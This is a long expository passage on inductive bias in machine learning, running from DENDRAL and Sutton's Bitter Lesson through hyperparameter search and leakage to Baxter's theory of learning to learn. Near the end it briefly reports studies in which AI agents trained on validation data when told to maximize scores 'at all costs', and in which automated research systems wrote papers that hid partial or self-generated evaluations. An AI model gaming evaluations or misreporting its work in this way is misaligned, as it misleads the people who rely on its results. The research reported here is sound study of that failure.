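In an informal test, the team took about a dozen published papers in which chemists had identified a molecule and gave DENDRAL the constraints that each paper reported. The program often found other structures that also fit, but further experimental data showed that the chemist's structure was right in all but one case. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the chemists may have used knowledge that they did not report or that DENDRAL's language could not easily express. The test was small, but it fits Baxter's second limit, because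 the chemists had the knowledge needed to solve the problem but their papers did not contain all of it.

### What chemists could tell Meta-DENDRAL

A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, avoided part of the bottleneck by learning rules from data instead of interviews. It took the spectra of molecules with known structures and searched for rules about which bonds break. Tom Mitchell, who worked on the project, argued a few years later that learning requires bias.

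The program first listed the ways each known molecule could have broken to produce the observed fragments. It then searched for patterns of atoms around the broken bonds that recurred in many molecules, starting with very general patterns and adding detail where the data supported it. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and removed those with weak support. A typical rule specified a small group of atoms and which bond in it tends to break.

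A spectrum alone cannot determine such rules, because a fragment of a given mass can often arise in many ways. Meta-DENDRAL therefore needed a bias, and chemists supplied one that they called the half-order theory. Lindsay and colleagues list its main constraints, which DENDRAL also used to test candidate structures:

- Only single bonds break, and no more than three break in one process. Double and triple bonds stay intact, as do the bonds in aromatic rings (such as benzene).
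- Two bonds to the same carbon atom do not both break, leaving aside bonds to hydrogen.
- At most two hydrogen atoms move from one fragment to another.

These constraints exclude many possibilities. In a molecule with 20 single bonds, there are 1,048,575 ways to choose one or more bonds to break. Only 1,350 of them involve three bonds or fewer, before the other constraints remove any. The chemists only had to say what was implausible in general, and the program learned from the data which bonds break in which compounds. With this help, Meta-DENDRAL rediscovered known rules for two classes of molecules and found new ones for three related families of steroids.

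The project had an advantage that most fields lack, because chemists already drew molecules as atoms joined by lines, and a program could manipulate these drawings directly. Lindsay and colleagues say they were fortunate to find the right level of abstraction, and note that most applications have no equivalent of DENDRAL's complete list of possible structures.

Lindsay and colleagues also acknowledge the drawback of relying on constraints. DENDRAL "finds only what it is looking for", so it never proposes a structure on the list of unstable ones, even if that structure is the right answer. They still wanted as many such biases as possible, because without them the list of candidates would have been unmanageable.

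Few laboratories used the whole DENDRAL system, even though its chemistry was good, and by 1993 it no longer ran. It helped most when it returned between about a dozen and a hundred candidate structures. When it returned only a few, the chemist could probably have managed without it, and a list of a thousand left the problem unsolved.

### Image features, by hand and by learning

Computer vision researchers had no notation like the chemists' drawings. They had to decide what a program should measure in an image, although much of their knowledge of how to see was tacit. SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, finds distinctive points in an image and describes the area around each one with 128 numbers. It divides the area into a four-by-four grid and records how strongly edges run in eight directions in each square. It measures these directions relative to the main direction at that point,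 so the description changes little when the image is rotated. Dalal and Triggs's pedestrian detector used a related feature, HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), which counts edge directions in small cells across an image window and adjusts the counts for local contrast.

Both features build in the knowledge that small shifts and changes in lighting rarely change what an object is. A learning program then worked only with these numbers, not the pixels, so it could not recover any useful information the features had discarded.

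Learned features overtook hand-made ones in the ImageNet competition of 2012. Programs trained on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and each had five guesses per test image. A convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, later known as AlexNet, missed the right category for 15.3% of images. The second-best entry, which relied on hand-made features, missed 26.2%. Two years later, Ross Girshick and colleagues made a closer comparison in object detection. Their system used the same method as an earlier one to find regions of an image that might contain an object, but classified those regions with a convolutional network instead of hand-made features. It scored 53.7% on a standard measure of precision, compared with 35.1% for the earlier system. By 2015, networks had cut the ImageNet error below 5%.

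AlexNet still contained human knowledge. Its designers chose convolution and enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. Many of the patterns its first layer learned to detect were edges in various directions, much like those that SIFT and HOG measure. The earlier researchers had therefore chosen a sensible first step, but they could not specify by hand how to combine edges, through several further layers, into something that distinguishes one breed of dog from another.

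### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, treats the defeat of hand-made features as one case of a pattern running through 70 years of AI research. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He argues that general methods that make use of more computation win in the end by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The argument rests on four historical observations:

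1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning.

A roughly true assumption would produce the second and third of these, as the table of invented errors shows. Sutton adds that encoding knowledge takes time away from work on general methods, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale. But "always" is too strong, since the blurring that Dalal and Triggs tested made results worse immediately.

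His first case is chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search made the difference, but the example is mixed because Deep Blue also used a lot of chess knowledge. It judged positions using about 8,000 features, many of which its designers had worked out and tuned by hand with advice from grandmasters.

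Go is a cleaner case, because in 2017 DeepMind compared two versions of its Go program that shared the same type of network, learning method and search. AlphaGo Master had started from records of human games and used hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and took only the stones on the board as input. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games. The match doesn't show which part of the human knowledge made AlphaGo Master weaker, or whether different amounts of training contributed to the result. DeepMind also trained a separate network on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, so accurate knowledge of expert moves was not the best guide to winning.

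Sutton describes a 1970s speech recognition competition funded by DARPA, the US military research agency. Some entrants encoded knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods based on hidden Markov models won out. These models treat speech as a series of hidden states and assume that the sound at each moment depends only on the current state. That assumption is false, because each sound in real speech affects its neighbors. The winning methods therefore had a strong and inaccurate bias of their own. Deep neural networks, which do not need that assumption, later replaced them.

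Sutton's last example is computer vision. He writes that researchers have discarded SIFT and similar ideas, and that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two later studies that support him. One examined 20 years of papers from a leading vision conference and found "a strong adherence" to the essay's principles. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of results, because it mainly shows what researchers chose to work on. The other study compared results for a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. It found that general techniques for making neural networks train stably helped significantly more than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

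### How far does the lesson reach?

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that even a general method needs a bias, and Sutton's examples have them. AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the rules of Go and a convolutional network suited to the grid. They also built in the knowledge that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. One can read Sutton as recommending weaker biases, which are easier to get right. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020; first published in 1998) makes a similar point about features. Specifying the right features for a field requires finding them first. Assuming that some small set of good features exists is a much weaker commitment and leaves the learner to find them, though the learner will still fail if no such set exists.

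Sutton's cases also come from fields with plenty of data. A program can play millions of games of chess or Go against itself, because the rules determine exactly what each move does and who won. Recorded speech and photographs are abundant too. Cheaper computation does not help in the same way when each example is a patient in a clinical trial or a week of laboratory work. A learner in these fields may never get enough data for a roughly true assumption to start making its predictions worse.

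Sutton's essay doesn't separate beliefs about how people think from knowledge of the world's structure. It is best known for warning against building in "how we think we think", and the chess and Go programs fit that description well. But Sutton extends the warning to "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", which he regards as part of an endlessly complex outside world. His examples give little support to this broader claim, and convolution, which he credits in the same essay, is a symmetry constraint. A player's account of how to choose a move may be wrong or incomplete, while the laws of physics are the same in every direction. In the experiments on molecules and colliding objects, building in true symmetries often continued to improve results as computation grew, although some unconstrained networks have matched the constrained ones.

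The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He argued that the success of deep learning in vision depends on human ingenuity, because people designed convolution to handle objects that can appear anywhere in the frame. A network that had to learn this for itself would need much more computation. Brooks also argued that researchers had moved their effort from designing features to designing networks, and that this work should be counted in the total resources used. He doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. The success of vision transformers, which build in less of this structure, has since weakened his argument about convolution.

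Large language models, which learn by predicting text that people wrote, have revived the argument. Many of their developers see them as the clearest success of the bitter lesson, since they improve with more data and computation. Sutton, who is less sure, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such models use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

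Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had set out the reasons earlier that year in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that a system trained to imitate human thought may inherit its mistakes. A system trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and it would have needed to interact with the world to discover that Newton's account was incomplete. This is Baxter's first limit applied to the whole written record instead of a single expert.

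Patel objected that imitation and experience work well together, because a model that has learned from text has a much better starting point for learning by trial and error. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also questioned the ideal of learning from experience alone. A zebra can run soon after birth, far too early to have learned how by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Karpathy compares training on text to a crude form of evolution, because it gives a network a starting point that nobody could have written by hand.

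## How far can practitioners find the right bias by trial and error?

Practitioners who cannot put their knowledge of a domain into a program can still try many biases and keep the one that works best. They usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model with each bias on the training set, compare the models on a validation set, and measure the best model's error on a test set, ideally only once. The models may differ in their features, their type of learner, or their hyperparameters, which are settings practitioners fix before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network.

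### A search over biases

Gordon and desJardins describe this work as a search on several levels. On the lowest level, a learner searches a hypothesis space for a rule that fits the examples. One level up, a person or a program searches for a good bias, so each candidate is a whole hypothesis space or an order for searching one. In their example of stable and unstable blocks, one candidate could use size, color and shape, and another could use only size and color. Cross-validation is a search on this level. A third level determines which biases are candidates and in what order to try them, for instance "start with the smallest sets of features". In 1995 they knew of no program that searched more than three levels.

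They recommend trial and error when knowledge is scarce, because each test adds to that knowledge. If a learner that uses only shape clearly beats the others on held-out blocks, the practitioner has learned that shape matters. But the levels are mainly a convenience for the designer, since the whole search is still a single learner with its own bias.

### Choosing among 100 million models

With enough candidates, a bad one could score well on the validation set by luck. Goldblum and colleagues show that this danger grows slowly, using the same union bound that limits how many examples a finite hypothesis space needs. For a single model chosen in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its validation error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of validation examples. With N models and an acceptable failure probability of δ, the union bound gives

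gap ≤ √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Goldblum and colleagues consider a very generous list of 100 million models and a validation set of 20,000 examples. For 99% confidence, ln N is 18.4 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so the gap is at most √(23.0/40,000), or 2.4 percentage points. Their paper gives 3.4%, but that is the value for 10,000 examples. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, for other cases.

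| Models compared | 500 validation examples | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 million | 15.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

With 20,000 validation examples, going from 10,000 models to 100 million raises the bound on the gap between validation error and true error by only about half a percentage point, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models. The size of the validation set matters much more.

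Goldblum and colleagues go further and argue that tens of thousands of examples would be enough to choose among all models that fit in a very short program, since 280 characters of code can express a nearly state-of-the-art vision model. This is too optimistic if every 280-character string counts as a candidate. At seven bits per character, the same formula gives a gap of 18 points with 20,000 examples. Real code is more predictable than random characters, so a more careful count would give a smaller gap.

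The calculation depends on three assumptions. The validation and test data must come from the same source. The list must contain a good model, since validation cannot reduce the approximation error. The list must also be fixed before anyone sees the validation data. Practitioners normally violate this last assumption, because they look at the latest score before deciding what to try next.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) show in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* how a search that reacts to its results can still satisfy the last assumption. Suppose the searcher submits 50 models and learns only whether each one beats the best so far. If the searcher's random choices are fixed in advance, each possible sequence of answers leads to one particular model, so one could in principle list all these models beforehand. There are about 14 million sequences in which the seventh improvement is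 the last. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the gap at that point is at most 4.7 points. If the searcher sees exact scores, many more sequences are possible and the guarantee weakens.

Computation is a more serious obstacle than overfitting. Training 100 million models one after another, at five minutes each, would take about 950 years. Practitioners can try only a tiny fraction of these models, so they need a good idea of which ones to try.

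### Reusing the same test set for years

Machine learning researchers have compared models on the same public test sets for years, which gives some evidence of how much overfitting this kind of search causes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

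The order of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If years of tuning to particular test images had caused the drop in accuracy, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new candidate images. Their comparison shows that most of the progress was real, though it cannot exclude a small amount of overfitting that affects all models equally.

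A later study of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, which Bertran and colleagues summarize, also found little overfitting. Goldblum and colleagues explain such results with their calculation, but it assumes a fixed list, whereas benchmark researchers react to each other's scores. Another explanation is that the models people submit tend to make similar mistakes, so they offer fewer chances for a lucky winner than the same number of unrelated models would.

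Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the rule against tuning on test data. They used five benchmarks with eight networks each. They made 30 runs per network, each with a different split of the data, and tried 30 random settings in each run, which gave 36,000 trained models. They compared the settings that did best on the validation set and on the test set. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language task. When they tuned every network on the test set, only 2 of the 40 changed rank. However, they picked settings at random, without using earlier results, so a person who adjusts settings step by step could overfit more.

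Benchmarks that report many separate scores may be less safe to reuse. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks that track the best result so far under any weighting of several criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required test set size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. It also grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit proportional to the square root of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

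Small datasets are also riskier. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran experiments on 2,047 tables of data with a median of about 1,900 rows. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Choosing among models by their test scores inflated it by 0.04 on average, and picking the luckiest of ten random starting points inflated it by 0.045. The second effect disappeared at 5,000 rows. (Roth also cites the ImageNet drops as evidence that test-set reuse had inflated scores, which is the explanation that Recht and colleagues rejected.)

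An inflated score does no harm if the search still picks a good model. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) therefore measured how often tuning passes over a better setting it had already found. They reanalyzed the records of several large tuning studies, leaving out runs where tuning brought almost no improvement at any point. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final choice performed best on test data among the settings that had ranked first at some point in the search. In about 10%, it performed worse than the default or the first setting tried, so the practitioner would have done better without tuning.

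### Leakage

Mistakes in preparing the data can also make a validation score misleading, and a larger validation set doesn't help. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that arises from how people collect, sample or process the data. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure from features that included the use of drugs to treat it. Another put images of the same patients in both the training and the test set, although its claim was about new patients.

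Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024, their list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals do not show how common leakage is, because they come from reviews that found errors, and the proportions differ widely between reviews. A review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122.

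Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars in detail. Their search returned 124 papers, of which 12 made such predictions, tested them on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only those four claimed a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a simple, decades-old method. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. Anyone who had relied on the published scores would have chosen the wrong kind of hypothesis space for this problem.

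One of the four papers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Roth found that processing the two together in such ways is nearly harmless on average, never inflating AUC by more than 0.005. Averages over thousands of datasets are evidently a poor guide to how an error will affect a particular study.

Practitioners cannot detect some types of leakage without knowledge of the domain. Kapoor and Narayanan give no general rule for deciding which features are legitimate, because that depends on what people will know when they need the prediction. Practitioners cannot use the held-out score to find an illegitimate feature, since the feature improves that score.

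### How much does skill matter?

Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, measured how much the result depends on the person doing the search. They asked 31 people to tune the same image-recognition network on the same data, with 13,000 training images and 500 each for validation and testing. Each participant had up to two hours and could adjust 15 hyperparameters. Everyone started from the same random weights.

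Accuracy depended heavily on the settings. In a separate trial with 320 random settings, it averaged 42% with a standard deviation of 24 points. Participants' months of experience with deep learning correlated with their final accuracy at 0.60, and experienced participants needed fewer attempts. Still, accuracy differed by as much as five points among the experts. This was a small study of a single task, and people with more experience may have differed in other ways.

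Part of the skill was relying on other people's work. Most of the experienced participants started with the default values for the 11 optional settings and adjusted from there, while novices changed the settings immediately and reported more guessing. Everyone who began with the defaults reached an accuracy above 50%. Defaults are a bias that earlier practitioners found by trial and error, and a newcomer can use them without knowing why they work.

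Differences in skill and effort also make it hard to tell which bias is better, because a researcher may tune a new method carefully and run the older ones with poor settings. Anand and colleagues cite studies of language models and image generators in which several supposedly new models did no better than existing ones after sufficient tuning. Fregonara and colleagues cite a study in which an ordinary baseline outperformed several specialized methods once researchers had tuned just three of its settings. When Fregonara and colleagues themselves tuned one network on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 networks moved up in the ranking, whereas only two changed rank when all were treated equally.

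### Automated search

Programs can do much of this work. The simplest method tries random settings within given ranges, and others use earlier results to decide what to try next. Programs can also design the network itself. Two of the top models in Recht and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, NASNet and PNASNet, came from such architecture searches. They remained among the top three on the new images, so the advantage of their designs extended beyond the old test set.

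*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with AI agents based on large language models. The task was to improve the training of a small language model with about 50 million parameters. Each of nine methods had 24 hours on one graphics processor and three separate attempts, and each trial lasted five minutes. Most methods could adjust only 14 settings, but one agent could rewrite the training code. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

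| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Starting configuration | 0.991 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent that edits code, using Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| Agent that edits code, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical method | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid, using Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 |
| Hybrid, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

TPE estimates which regions of the search space have produced good results and samples more from them. The hybrid combines another classical method with a language model. On 30% of the trials, the language model sees that method's current estimates and can replace its proposal. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best as a complement to classical methods. With the models of early 2026, though, the best code-editing agent performed so similarly to TPE that three attempts are too few to show which is better.

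Human knowledge contributed to all of these results. Every method started from a configuration by Andrej Karpathy. A program extracted the 14 settings from the code, but people chose their ranges, such as 4 to 24 layers. If the best network had 40 layers, no method restricted to those ranges could have found it. Anand and colleagues add that automated tuning has its own hyperparameters, so it partly shifts the problem to choosing those.

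### AI agents that design models

An agent that can write any code can search outside the ranges that someone chose for it. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared 12 agent configurations with the best human results it had collected on six tasks. The table shows one configuration, Claude Code with an Opus model and no prepared references to human methods.

| Task | Better score is | Best human result | Agent |
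|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying bird species (CUB200) | higher | 0.9310 | 0.9355 |
| Recognizing emotions in text (GoEmotions) | higher | 0.5518 | 0.5553 |
| Classifying papers in a citation network (ogbn-arxiv) | higher | 0.7803 | 0.7458 |
| Predicting links between proteins (ogbl-ppa) | higher | 0.7655 | 0.6488 |
| Forecasting transformer temperatures (ETTh1) | lower | 0.3748 | 0.5047 |
| Forecasting weather (Weather) | lower | 0.2170 | 0.2518 |

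The agent narrowly beat the best human result on the first two tasks and was well behind on some of the others. Prepared references hardly changed its average rank among the 13 entries, which was 5.00 with them and 5.17 without. The human results had an average rank of 2.67, a demanding standard because each is the best from a whole field. Agents do well against a wider range of competitors. In *AutoScientists* (Gao and Fang, 2026), a team of agents reached an average leaderboard percentile of 74.4 on 24 biomedical tasks.

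To study where an agent's good ideas come from, Bertran and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus develop models for eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred rounds. The agent could ask for validation scores but could not see the validation examples. Its scores on the validation set and on a hidden test set stayed close throughout, so it barely overfitted. A second program then condensed the agent's strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent, given only this note and the training data, came within 5% of the first agent's result, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had set a new record.

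Such a short note works only because the new agent already knows standard practice. The names of network types and training methods stand for long descriptions that both agents learned from human writing. The note was still necessary, since an agent without it only matched the first agent's first attempt. The search therefore selected a good combination of known options, and much of the bias came from the language model's training. In *MLExpert* (2026), a model also learns from the results of its own experiments on real machine-learning tasks, which is a way of learning a bias across tasks.

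Agents also make the mistakes that practitioners make. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score "at all costs", the agents often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested systems that carry out research and write papers. Some of the systems' papers did not disclose that the system had evaluated its method on only part of the data, or on data it had generated.

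*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) examined agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep changes that improve a benchmark score. Under existing methods for choosing changes, up to 20.7% of those accepted were not real improvements. A stricter statistical procedure reduced this to zero, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. The false improvements therefore did little harm to final performance, but a developer reading the record of accepted changes would have drawn many wrong conclusions about what works.

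Automation thus reduces the need for skill in tuning, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. In Roth's experiments, changing the performance measure changed which model ranked higher on 31% of the datasets, and search cannot determine which measure suits the purpose. Someone must also make sure that the held-out data resemble the cases that matter. An agent that only maximizes the validation score would keep the blood-pressure drugs as a feature, because they make the prediction almost trivial. To exclude them, it would have to know that a doctor wants the prediction before prescribing anything. It cannot learn this from the validation score, though a language model may well have learned it from medical texts.

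## Can a learner acquire its bias from related tasks?

People who have tuned many models reuse what worked on earlier problems. In the 1990s Baxter worked out how a program could do something similar by using data from many related tasks to choose its own hypothesis space. He also worked out how much data it would need. He called this bias learning, and others call it "learning to learn" or meta-learning.

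### Why one task is not enough

With a single task, the ideal hypothesis space contains only the best rule, so looking for the space is the same as looking for the rule. Baxter extends this point to any fixed set of tasks. A program that adjusts its bias to suit those tasks, and is never given others, is doing ordinary learning with a larger hypothesis space. Choosing a space is a separate problem only if the learner will face new tasks.

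For example, a learner might face a series of tasks with 20 yes-or-no features, where the rule differs from task to task but uses only features 3 and 7. The learner is told that the same two features always matter, but not which two. In the first task, the label is positive whenever feature 3 is "yes". Learning this rule perfectly identifies only one of the two features, which leaves 19 possible pairs. If the second task depends on feature 7, only the pair of features 3 and 7 fits both tasks.

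### Baxter's model

In ordinary learning theory, a task is a probability distribution that generates inputs and their labels. Baxter defines an environment of tasks as a set of such distributions, together with a probability distribution Q that determines how often each task comes up. In face recognition, one task might be to tell Mary's face from all others, another to do the same for Joe, and so on for everyone the learner could meet.

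The learner starts with a family of hypothesis spaces instead of a single one. In the example with 20 features, the family has 190 spaces, one for each pair of features, and each space contains the 16 rules that use only that pair. Bias learning then has four steps:

1. Draw n tasks independently from the environment.
2. Draw m labeled examples of each task.
3. For each hypothesis space, find the lowest training error that any of its rules achieves on each task, and average these n numbers.
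4. Choose the space with the lowest average.

The learner may use a different rule for every task, but all the rules have to come from the same space. In symbols, it minimizes

(1/n) × Σᵢ (lowest training error on task i of any rule in H)

over all the spaces H in the family. What it really wants is a space that contains a rule with low true error for a new task from the same environment. Baxter's main theorem connects the two. If n and m are large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every space in the family satisfies

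average error of its best rule on a new task ≤ average training error on the old tasks + ε.

A space that contained good rules for enough old tasks will therefore probably contain good rules for new ones. The guarantee is about the average error across tasks, so the space can still fail badly on some tasks, but not many. For example, if the best rules for new tasks have an average error of 2%, at most one new task in five can have a best rule with an error of 10% or more.

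### How many examples does each task need?

The example with 20 features is simple enough to calculate. A pair of features plus one rule for each task makes 190 × 16ⁿ possible combinations. If the rules in a combination have an average true error above ε, the probability that they fit all the examples of all n tasks is below e^(−εnm). The union bound, which gave the number of examples for a single finite hypothesis space, now gives

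m = (ln 16 + (ln 190 + ln(1/δ)) / n) / ε.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a learner with one task needs 127 examples. (The earlier figure for this problem was 122. The new one is higher because the formula counts rules that belong to several spaces more than once.) With ten tasks it needs 38 examples per task, and with 100 tasks it needs 29 per task. These numbers guarantee a low average error across the tasks, but not a low error on every task.

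The formula has the form a + b/n. Here a is the cost of choosing a rule once the right pair is known, and b is mostly the cost of finding the pair, which all the tasks share. Baxter obtained the same form for neural networks in which all tasks share the first layers and each has its own output network. The shared layers compute features of the input, and the output network combines them into an answer. If the shared part has W_R weights and each output network has W_O, the number of examples per task is roughly proportional to W_O + W_R/n. Learning n tasks together instead of one alone therefore reduces the number of examples per task by a factor of about

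gain = (W_O + W_R) / (W_O + W_R/n).

The table gives the results for 10,000 shared weights and 100 weights per task. The numbers of examples are relative because they leave out the factors that depend on ε and δ.

| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Gain | Examples for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 1 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 9.2 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 50.5 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 91.8 | 110,000 |

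Learning 100 tasks together takes only about twice as many examples in total as learning one task alone, or about one-fiftieth as many per task. Once the learner has good features, it only has to learn the 100 output weights for a new task, which takes about one-hundredth as many examples as starting from nothing.

The saving depends on the tasks having a lot in common. If the tasks instead share 100 weights and each has 10,000 of its own, learning 100 tasks together reduces the examples per task by only 1%. The gain formula also compares two upper bounds, so it could overstate the saving, because a learner with a single task may need fewer examples than its upper bound. Baxter later proved a lower bound of the same form for networks whose features are all yes-or-no, so the saving is real for those networks.

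### How many tasks does it take?

Finding features that also suit new tasks requires many tasks, as well as many examples of each. Baxter's bound on their number is of the order of

n = (1/ε²) × (W_R ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

For 10,000 shared weights and ε = 0.1, this is about 2.3 million tasks, and including the omitted constant factor would make the number larger. Baxter calls the bound "very large", but adds that it covers the worst case and that learners in practice are highly likely to need fewer tasks.

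Baxter tested this on a small artificial environment. Each input was a string of ten bits containing between one and four 1s, which gives 385 possible inputs. The label depended only on how many 1s there were. The four counts can be labeled in 16 ways, and excluding the two that give every input the same label leaves 14 functions. He drew between 1 and 21 tasks at random from these functions, allowing repeats, and trained a network with shared layers on up to 171 examples of each. The more tasks the network learned together, the fewer examples of each it needed.

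The shared features also improved with more tasks. A network that learned one function from 131 examples labeled all 385 inputs correctly, but its features did not separate inputs with two, three and four 1s, because that function gave them all the same label. With five tasks and 31 examples of each, the features separated all four groups, though they still varied a good deal within each group. With 13 tasks, they captured the structure perfectly. Thirteen is far fewer tasks than the bound requires, but the environment contained only 14 functions. Thirteen random draws from them include about nine different ones on average, so the learner had already trained on most of the possible tasks.

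### Learning a distance between Japanese characters

A harder test used printed Japanese characters and a different kind of bias, the measure of similarity in a nearest-neighbor method. Geman and colleagues had greatly improved this method for handwritten digits by designing a measure that allowed for small deformations. Baxter (2019), in *The Canonical Distortion Measure for Vector Quantization and Function Approximation*, a paper from the 1990s, derives such a measure from the tasks themselves. The distance between two inputs x and x′ is

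d(x, x′) = average of (f(x) − f(x′))² over all functions f in the environment.

Two pictures of an "A" in slightly different positions may differ in many pixels, but every good character classifier gives them the same label, so the distance between them is close to zero. If an environment contains only functions of the form ax², the distance between 3 and −3 is zero, because each of these functions has the same value at both.

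In *The Canonical Distortion Measure in Feature Space and 1-NN Classification*, Baxter and Bartlett proved that this measure is the best possible one for classifying an input by its single nearest neighbor, on average over the environment. They then tried to learn it from 90,918 images of 3,018 Japanese characters, about 30 of each. They chose Japanese because an alphabet of 26 letters would leave too few new characters for a test. They trained a network to learn features for recognizing 400 of the characters, then used those features to calculate the distance between two images.

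They used this distance to classify test images of all 3,018 characters, including 2,618 that the network had not been trained to recognize. The error was 7.5%, compared with 4.8% for a system whose features and nearest-neighbor method experts had designed for the same data. The learned distance came fairly close to that result without any tuning. However, the network's training data did include images of the new characters, labeled only as none of the other 400, so it was not trained to tell them apart.

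### Learning a prior

Baxter also developed a Bayesian version of the theory, in which the prior comes from the environment. In *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2019), written in the 1990s, he calls this prior objective because it describes how often tasks occur rather than what someone believes about them.

A learner that knew the objective prior for faces would need very little data. One picture of Jon would rule out almost every classifier for another person. A few more, with Jon smiling, frowning or bearded, would rule out classifiers for smiles and beards. The priors people usually place on a network's weights don't favor face-like rules, so the same network would need thousands of pictures with those priors.

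The learner does not know the objective prior, but it can start with a set of candidate priors, assign a probability to each, and update these probabilities as it meets new tasks. For large n, Baxter shows that the information it needs per task is about

a′ + b′ × (ln n)/n,

where a′ is the amount needed by a learner that already knows the true prior, and b′ depends on how many dimensions the set of candidate priors has. Unlike the earlier bound, this is an estimate of the actual amount. It also shows when learning several tasks together is pointless. If the learner already knows the true prior, b′ disappears and other tasks have nothing to add.

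### Pretraining and in-context learning

Today, learners most often acquire a bias from other tasks through pretraining, in which developers train a network on a large, general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. An image classifier trained on ImageNet closely resembles Baxter's network, because its 1,000 categories share every layer except the last, where each has its own weights. Baxter had observed that people usually treat such a problem as one task with many labels, although they could equally well treat it as many tasks with shared features. A developer who keeps the shared layers and trains a new output layer reuses the learned features for a new task.

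Baxter's guarantee applies if the new task comes from the same environment as the old ones. Recognizing a new kind of dog or bird might reasonably count as a task from ImageNet's environment. The guarantee doesn't cover classifying microscope images of tissue, which falls outside that environment, although pretraining on photographs often helps with such images.

In in-context learning, a network receives a few labeled examples as part of its input and labels a new case without changing its weights. Large language models can do this because their training text contains many small patterns that can be inferred from earlier words and that continue in later ones. This goes further than Baxter's scheme, where a designer still supplies the procedure that fits the output layer to a new task, because training also produces the procedure for learning from examples.

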